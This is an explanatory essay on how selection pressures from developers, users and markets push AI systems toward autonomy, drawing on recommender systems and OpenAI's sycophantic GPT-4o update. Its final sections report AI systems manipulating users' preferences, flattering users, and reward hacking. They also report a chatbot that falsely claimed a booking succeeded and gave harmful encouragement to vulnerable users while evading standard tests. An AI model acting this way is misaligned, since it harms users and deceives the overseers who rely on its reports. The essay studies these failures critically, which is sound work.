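# How developers, users and markets select for AI systems that act on their own

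## Selection and design as two routes to autonomous AI

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person requesting, approving or checking each step. A program that reads an inbox overnight, answers what it can and leaves a summary for the morning is much more autonomous than a chatbot that drafts an email on request. Developers can produce autonomous systems by design, deciding in advance what a system should pursue and how freely it should act, then building to that plan. They can also produce them by selection, in which people keep and copy some versions of a product more than others because of how those versions perform, whether or not anyone intends the overall result. For example, a company that compares two versions of its assistant every month and always ships the one that users come back to may have a very independent assistant after three years, even if no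 one planned it.

Developers designed much of AI's autonomy deliberately. By 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had divided the future of AI into five stages, the third of which was agents that could spend several days acting for a user. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) recounts that the company then released Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, in January 2025, and Codex, which carries out software engineering tasks of many steps, that May. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page on AI risk from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the labs' decision to build agents to business sense, since users want them. If that is right, design and selection are hard to separate. A company may plan an agent because its customers kept choosing the more independent product, and it will then select among many drafts of that agent.

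### Tools, agents and the degrees between them

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known version of the distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticized the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the safety of future superhuman AI, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another.

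Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given data D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would score well. The agent instead executes A. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can therefore build either one, and Karnofsky thought nearly all software allowed this separation. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of how even a very general AI would work.

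But separability also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky himself described how programmers could give a tool more freedom to collect data by letting it skip particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator reported doing this all the time, writing a script that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, giving it the power to act on as little human input as possible. The administrator called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural, but admitted that the resulting agents still produce surprises.

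So there are many arrangements between a map and a driverless taxi. Four rungs are enough for most purposes:

1. Suggest: the system proposes an action and a person carries it out.
2. Act after approval: the system carries out the action, but waits for a yes first.
3. Act and report: the system completes a task that someone gave it, and a person looks at the result or the log afterwards.
4. Act unasked: the system starts tasks that nobody gave it, going by what the person would probably want.

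The highest level of autonomy adds initiative, which means acting or offering to act without being asked. Systems at lower levels can also show initiative. For example, an assistant may notice a calendar conflict and ask whether to move a meeting, but still wait for approval before moving it.

Other scales have more levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels, each named for the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs a sign-off, which puts that level somewhere between the second and third rungs above. The paper places the coding agent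 Devin at the approver level. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

A system's autonomy is distinct from its skill. An expert system can be limited to making suggestions while a crude script runs unattended all night. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's decision, a view that *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an agent can do separately from what its operators allow it to do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a model that has only become better at its tasks can look like one that people have given more freedom to act on its own.

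### What selection requires

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The population evolves while these conditions hold. The conditions do not require genes; Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would also work, and that the individuals can be anything with variation, reproduction and heritability. Selection does not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

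AI development fairly easily meets the three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differential success. Variation comes from training runs, which produce multiple checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior), and from developers trying out different standing instructions, rewards and default settings. Inheritance occurs because developers build new versions from the last version's weights, code, training data or prompts, and rivals copy whatever they can see. Differential success occurs because developers score the variants, ship the better ones and drop the rest. Buyers then keep some finished products and drop others, so selection can operate at several levels at once. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) used much the same three conditions to predict that competition will produce selfish AI.

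Selection does not necessarily make AI systems more autonomous. Lewontin later applied his three conditions to individual traits, in a passage quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, and wrote that any trait that meets all three may be expected to evolve. Autonomy would have to differ between versions, carry over from one version to the next, and either improve performance on whatever people measure or vary with a trait that does. Cattle breeders who select for milk, for example, also get whatever other traits vary with it. Breeding is a closer comparison here than evolution in the wild, since developers can look ahead and produce variants on purpose.

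Whether a variant has an advantage can depend on the conditions in which it is tested. Lewontin described experiments in which RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. Similarly, an assistant that never stops to ask the user anything might score higher than its rivals on a benchmark that counts finished tasks, but the same or lower on a survey of whether users trust it. Lewontin also thought his colleagues were far too ready to believe in selection among units other than individual organisms, since almost nobody had verified it directly. Claims about selection among AI products deserve the same suspicion until there are data to support them.

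Markets add a complication because firms act for reasons of their own. The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that these reasons matter less than they seem to. Under uncertainty, no firm can know which action will maximize its profit. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors, regardless of how it came to act as it did. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still driving, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

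Alchian's example about wages is closer to the AI case. Suppose real wages rise and every businessman says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor relative to capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm comes to use less labor relative to capital even if no individual firm has changed. By the same logic, customers may have rewarded each step toward an agent even if the company sincerely says that it never set out to build one. Alchian also made room for purposeful action through imitation and innovation, which he treated as the economic counterparts of heredity and mutation, with positive profits in the place of natural selection.

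He was also wary of reading too much into survival. If two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping once the early winner is no longer ahead, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years by chance alone. A single long-lived autonomous product is therefore weak evidence that autonomy is why it lasted.

### Why users and markets might prefer agents

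Lewontin and Alchian explain how selection works, but not what it favors. The independent researcher Gwern argues that it favors agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay written against Karnofsky's default picture. Gwern argues that what people really want from Google Maps is to be at their destination without having driven, rather than to get good advice.

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, limits how much a process gains when only some of its steps speed up. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A human who accounts for half the delay in a trading system therefore limits the speedup to a factor of two. Keeping the human also means losing more potential output as the machine gets faster. If a program needs 45 minutes for a task and its reviewer needs 5, removing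 the reviewer raises output by 11 percent. When the program needs only 5 minutes, removing the reviewer doubles output, and at 30 seconds it multiplies output by eleven.

Human error can also favor AI systems that act on their own. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and had the program check for blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. Gwern reports that from around 2007, wins came increasingly from exploiting mistakes by the opposing human, including misclicks.

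But Amdahl's law covers only time, and reviews also catch errors. If a review costs *c*, and a share *p* of actions contain an error that the reviewer would catch and that would otherwise cost *L*, dropping the review is worthwhile only when *c* is greater than *p* × *L*. Better systems make *p* smaller, as the system administrator found. In medicine or banking, *L* can be huge. Gwern grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Firms can also spend less than it would cost to check everything by reviewing a sample or limiting what the program may do, as trading firms do with algorithms that act too fast for a person to follow.

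*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, estimates the economy-wide incentive to build autonomous AI. It compares a "Tool World," where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World," where AI can also replace workers and researchers and copy itself. Across simulations running from 2025 to 2045, Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of runs, those with inefficient agents and too little computing power. The gap partly reflects the model's assumption that human population growth limits growth in Tool World. The model also assumes that the safety problems have been solved, so the figure is best read as the potential gain if agents work.

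Gwern next argues on logical grounds that agents can do whatever tools can. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so an agent matches a tool where acting is useless and does better where acting helps. The argument depends mostly on two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to make up for the losses. The proof also applies only to the best possible agent. The one a customer gets may act when it should have asked, and it needs passwords and permissions that a tool can do without.

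Competition has not made all software autonomous. Spreadsheets and word processors have competed for decades, and they still sit idle until someone types. Amdahl's law would seem to predict strong pressure to automate the person's share of the work, since it takes up nearly all the time spent on a spreadsheet. That share was probably protected because it consisted of deciding what to calculate or write, which no program could do. If so, it is protected only until programs can make those decisions. The word "agent" also has two meanings that need separating: software that acts unprompted on someone's behalf, and software with goals of its own. A trading firm wants the first and has no use for the second, and selecting for the first does not automatically select for the second.

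The most ambitious claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Finding the point on a line where labels switch from "no" to "yes", to within 1 percent, takes on the order of 100 randomly placed examples, or about 7 if the learner picks each one by halving the remaining interval. For some skills, passive data is nearly useless, because a record of random robot-arm movements, for example, will contain almost no successful grips to learn from. Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional strength by learning from human games and became superhuman by playing itself.

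This argument is persuasive about training but much less so about products. Most of the actions on Gwern's list, such as directing attention, choosing which examples to study and setting the learning rate, take place inside the machine or the laboratory. A developer can use all of them and still ship a product that only answers questions. Nearly all the computation used to train chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation also went into predicting fixed text, with a small amount of further training afterwards. That point has weakened as labs have moved more of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and earns rewards. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the leading dissent on the economics. Gwern sums up its position as a bet that narrow tools will win commercially despite the benefits of agency.

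In a footnote, Gwern argues that Google Maps, designed as a tool, has evolved into an agent through its commercial use. He supposes that Google constantly runs A/B tests on it, showing different versions to random groups of users and keeping whichever gets more use. Drivers follow the routes, which shifts traffic and produces new data that feeds back into the system. Gwern documents none of these tests. In the process he describes, the whole loop of staff, experiments and drivers pursues usage, while the route planner itself still gives users a route.

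Three questions make disputes like this one easier to resolve: what people measured, who chose which versions to keep, and whether autonomy rose or fell. Answering the second also tests any claim that nobody decided to build an agent, because a manager who keeps a more independent version for its independence has made that decision. If Gwern's account of Google Maps is accurate, the measure was usage, Google's staff chose which versions to keep based on what drivers did, and the directions given to drivers stayed at the lowest level of autonomy throughout.

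## Recommender systems: how raising a metric changed what the systems did

YouTube and Facebook went through a much better documented version of the process that Gwern imagined for Google Maps. Both companies run recommender systems, programs that choose which videos or posts to show each user and in what order. Over about a decade, their staff changed the metric these programs had to raise, from roughly the chance of a click to measures that covered what people did for hours afterwards, or what their friends did with a post. The programs still only chose items, but they chose different ones, and they could now raise the metric by changing users' tastes as well as by serving them.

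### YouTube's move from clicks to sessions

In 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, but few people watched them, according to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system*. The company then built personal recommendations by comparing each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers, and until 2012 it tuned them to produce views. A view takes only a click, so uploaders could gain views with a misleading title or thumbnail. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click through several videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms, and the system would count each click as a success even though the fan hadn't found the highlights.

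On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in ranking videos. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it told creators that it now favored videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter." Suppose people watch one video for ten minutes and then leave the site, but watch another for five minutes and then spend 40 minutes on other videos. Ranking by clicks favors whichever video has the better thumbnail, ranking by time spent on the video itself favors the first, and ranking by time spent in the whole session favors the second. YouTube was therefore already trying to optimize viewers' later behavior in 2012. It expected the change to make viewers happier and increase revenue.

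Views on YouTube fell by 20 percent at once. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* put the average at 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 that January, but reported that total time on the site had also fallen. YouTube said that total watch time rose immediately. If the 20 percent fall in views and the 17 percent rise in minutes per view cover the same weeks, total viewing fell by about 7 percent, which fits Softpedia's account better than YouTube's. Either way, YouTube kept the new metric even though the old one dropped, which suggests that the change was deliberate.

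Optimizing for watch time fixed one problem but created another, since people can stay up late watching random videos and regret it, as YouTube later acknowledged. Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Uploaders also adapted, some by shortening their videos to improve the share that people finished and others by lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics could backfire because it was optimizing for how a video contributed to a longer session.

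### Learning from the hours after a recommendation

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that YouTube used to apply reinforcement learning to whole sequences of recommendations. The program kept a running estimate of the user's state and updated it after each video. It used that estimate to give each of several million videos a probability of being recommended next. Google's engineers assigned rewards to users' activities, with zero for a recommended video that nobody clicked. Training adjusted the probability of each past recommendation in proportion to the total reward over the following 4 to 10 hours. A video that brought little reward itself could therefore be recommended more often if people who watched it went on to watch a lot more, whatever the reason.

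The program could not experiment freely on users, so it learned mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown them. A system trained this way can inherit the earlier system's biases, as Chen and colleagues demonstrated with ten imaginary items, with item *i* worth *i* points. The old system showed the worst items most often, choosing item *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55. A new system that learns naively from those logs chooses each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it. It recommends items 5 and 6 about 14 percent of the time each, and the best item less than 5 percent of the time.

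The remedy is to multiply each update by π/β, where π is the new system's probability of choosing the item and β is the old system's. Items that the old system rarely chose then get more weight, and the learner settles on item 10. In a live test on YouTube, this correction nearly tripled the proportion of suggestions from outside the previous system's top choices.

The live tests also show how easily a team can read a metric as a benefit. The correction did not detectably change viewing time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. The next change, which adapted the training to pages that show many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 percent but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 percent. They counted this result as an improvement too.

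Each change the team accepted became the control for the next test and supplied its training data. Chen and colleagues warned that later experiments could therefore not be compared with the earlier system, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains cannot simply be added up. Because of this moving baseline, the team knew that each version beat the one before it but could not tell from these tests how far the latest version had moved from the original.

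Developers have kept extending the period over which recommender systems optimize. A 2022 abstract on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page describes optimizing for users' return visits. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) refines the same method, which still learns from logs, to optimize for whole sessions.

### Facebook's points for interaction

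Facebook changed its ranking objective because engagement was falling. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on internal documents, describes charts from late 2017 that showed users liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. That December, the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Gizmodo, when Facebook introduced the term in January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented it as a way to put personal connections first.

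Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric gave a post one point for a like. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30, according to figures quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. Multipliers then depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, ten long comments would earn a post 300 points, while 100 likes would earn it 100. A quarrel could therefore score as well as a friendly conversation. Facebook had already counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

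Facebook's ranking also used "downstream MSI," a prediction of how people would reshare a post as it spread. While YouTube had extended its objective from one video to a session, Facebook extended its own to include other people's behavior, so a post could rank highly for one user because of what others were predicted to do with it later.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook to complain about the results of a change intended to bring friends and family together. The Wall Street Journal (2021) found his email quoted in internal documents. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled to get attention. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their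 posts toward outrage because it produced comments and reactions. Political Wire (2021) quotes their conclusion that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." Staff warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place.

These documents are good evidence that staff saw the problem, but weaker evidence of how much of it MSI caused. BuzzFeed had a business interest in the old ranking, and American politics was turbulent in those years. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the ranking changes were not to blame for divisions that had been growing for decades, according to News Media Alliance. Facebook chose to change the metric and knew which interactions would earn points. But the staff's warnings suggest that the feed's increased anger was a correlated trait, which rose because anger produced the comments and reshares that Facebook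 was counting.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those they would otherwise have seen. The audit recruited 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all of these in random order, without labels showing which set each tweet came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

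The table shows the differences between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| What participants rated | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
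| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to those they would have seen in chronological order, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranking made users spend more time on the platform. A team that looked only at those tests would have kept the ranking and had no reason to suspect that users disliked part of it. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make users happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test for retention and people return to what makes them feel good. Users instead reported more of every emotion measured, including both happiness and anger.

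The audit's main strength is that it holds constant whom each person follows, which earlier studies of emotional content often did not. But it captures only ten tweets per feed over about two weeks, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also measures reactions to single tweets, so it cannot show whether using the ranked feed for months changes people.

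### The incentive to change the user

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning programs take the second route. They called an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and showed that adding selection can lead the learner to act on it.

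Their simplest test with rewards is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The program trains only on its immediate reward, so it should always defect, and when trained alone it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and makes small random changes to their training settings. This fits Lewontin's three conditions for selection. In large populations the learners now often cooperated, giving up immediate reward for more later, even though each one still trained only on its immediate reward.

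The effect arises partly because the copying step compares learners after several rounds, when those that happened to cooperate are already benefiting. But it also appeared when copying happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be in a good position when it is scored.

They next built a toy simulation of a news recommender in which seeing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic and dull recommendations make readers leave. Selecting among 20 copies of the recommender for prediction accuracy improved accuracy sooner, but it also made the audience change faster and readers' interests change more. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so testing weaker ones would not have revealed it. The researchers also tried rotating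 learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues tested no company's process, so the comparison with industry is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A company might build a recommender that optimizes only for the next click, try 50 versions of it for a month, and keep the one with the most active users at the end. The company would then be selecting for effects over a month, even though no version was trained to produce them. Checking what each version was trained to maximize would not reveal this selection.

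*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over a longer horizon. In the simulation, users' tastes drifted toward whatever they expected to be shown, and users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The short-sighted recommender averaged an engagement score of 5.71. The long-sighted one averaged 7.49, largely by shifting users' tastes toward one of the predictable sets. Judged by the tastes users had started with, the short-sighted system's recommendations scored 1.99 and the long-sighted system's scored −0.08.

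The researchers then penalized the long-sighted system for moving people away from their original tastes, and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell 30 percent, to 5.28. That drop, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, is far larger than any of the gains for which YouTube adopted new methods, so a team that judged versions by engagement alone would discard the safer one.

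Both papers show what can happen in settings designed to make it possible. Krueger and colleagues wrote the audience shifts into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The YouTube tests don't settle the question. People watched 0.85 percent longer, but that may be because the recommendations suited them better.

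### Null results and better metrics

Large field experiments give some reason to doubt that ranking changes people much. Guess and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Milli and colleagues, tested how Facebook's and Instagram's ranking affected people's feelings about their political opponents. They found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Several other experiments also failed to find lasting changes in beliefs. Several studies of YouTube found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they went looking for those channels.

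These results count against the stronger claims about polarization. They are less relevant to the incentive in the simulations, which concerned what people want to watch rather than how they feel about the other party. An experiment that changes the feed for some users also cannot detect the effect that Facebook's researchers and BuzzFeed described, in which publishers rewrite their posts for everyone.

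The platforms also changed their metrics. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers it didn't ask. Two of its engineers told Arab News that the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube also demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and reports that this cut US watch time on such videos from recommendations outside people's subscriptions by 70 percent. When it demoted tabloid-style content, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, so in that case, at least, the content that drew clicks was also reducing watch time over the longer term.

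These are YouTube's own figures, and Mozilla argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of well-being. A predicted survey answer is also a proxy. Milli and colleagues tried something similar when they re-sorted the roughly 20 tweets per person by what each participant had asked to see more of. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Surveys can fix the gap between what people click and what they say they want, but they don't show whether what people want is good for anyone else.

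### The verdicts of 2026

American juries have since held companies responsible for how they designed these products. On March 25, 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) says held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. Meta appealed in July and disputes the finding that it set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*,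 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict concerns one person and whole services, so it is weak evidence of how much harm came from ranking rather than from other features. It is relevant to responsibility, though, because a company that picks the metric, runs the tests and releases the versions that score best will have trouble persuading a jury that it did not design the result.

### A longer horizon with the same few actions

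Recommenders support a narrower claim than the one they are often cited for, that selection turns a tool into an agent. YouTube's 2018 program could do little more than its 2008 program, which showed people videos. The 2018 program turned its estimate of the user's state into a set of probabilities and used them to pick videos. It did not plan an evening's viewing and check its progress, and engineers used the 4-to-10-hour horizon only in training it. It was also one of many programs that proposed candidates to a separate ranking model.

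Autonomy barely changed either. In both 2008 and 2018, the system recommended videos without an employee approving each list, and the viewer could ignore the list.

Selection changed which items the recommender systems favored, in ways that the companies had not requested and sometimes disliked, even though the systems had almost no freedom to act. A chatbot has far more freedom because it can write anything. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which drew partly on users' ratings, put that wider range of behavior under a similar kind of selection.

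## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: selection by user ratings and A/B tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to the longer of OpenAI's two postmortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

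### How OpenAI chose the update

OpenAI had already released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and trained the model on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

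The postmortem mentions only briefly that OpenAI also looks at "usage patterns" when it compares versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, found that usage mattered a great deal. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests on users, and a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and more of them returned each day.

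HH did worse with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to check this impression, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against its testers' unease, and it later called its decision to go with the numbers "the wrong call."

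People at OpenAI decided to release the version that brought users back, even though colleagues had already told them what was wrong with it. Nobody there seems to have wanted a sycophantic model, and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

The withdrawal took about two days. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, which dated from late March. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG had shown which was worse, but GG already differed greatly from earlier versions, so undoing one update left much of the problem in place. The Times found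 nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died, though the cases cannot be traced to a single update.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. Its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and proposed weighting long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than return visits, since HH had won on return visits too. In a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but even then, heavy use is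 poor evidence that someone is doing well.

### How a rating becomes a behavior

OpenAI's postmortems contain no figures for the rating signal. Meta published a detailed account of a very similar process in its own chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can leave on a response. The process has four steps:

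1. Ratings become training data. Only about one response in 1,000 gets a heart, so the team assembled a million responses in which 10 percent had one. It labeled those 1 and the rest 0.
2. A reward model learns to predict the rating. This second AI model reads up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability *p* that the latest response will get a heart. Its training penalty is −log *p* if the response got one and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not, so confident mistakes cost the most.
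3. The chatbot changes. It writes four responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training moves the chatbot toward the best one. Other reward models do the same for helpfulness and safety.
4. An A/B test compares the results, and the company can keep whichever version earns more hearts.

If the company then collects ratings on the winner, the loop starts again from a chatbot that users' earlier ratings have already shaped.

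Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. It came mostly from the chatbot becoming more cheerful, and was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes said it turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues classed this as reward hacking.

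Meta kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, but adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70 percent to 54 percent. OpenAI could have weakened its primary signal in the same way, without lowering that signal's weight.

Selection can also begin before any user sees a new version. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts each version later received. Han and colleagues therefore recommended using the score to screen releases. Because the score mainly captures a positive tone, they also recommended checking qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

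### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly such a loop can go wrong. Carroll had also led the simulations of recommenders that shifted users' tastes. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users and rate its responses. After each round, they trained the next version on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

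The chatbot behaved harmfully within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, where the simulated users rewarded support for what they already wanted to do, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, the tool it used to book travel returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.

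The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. An A/B test would probably miss it too, because the users being harmed would give higher ratings and raise the average.

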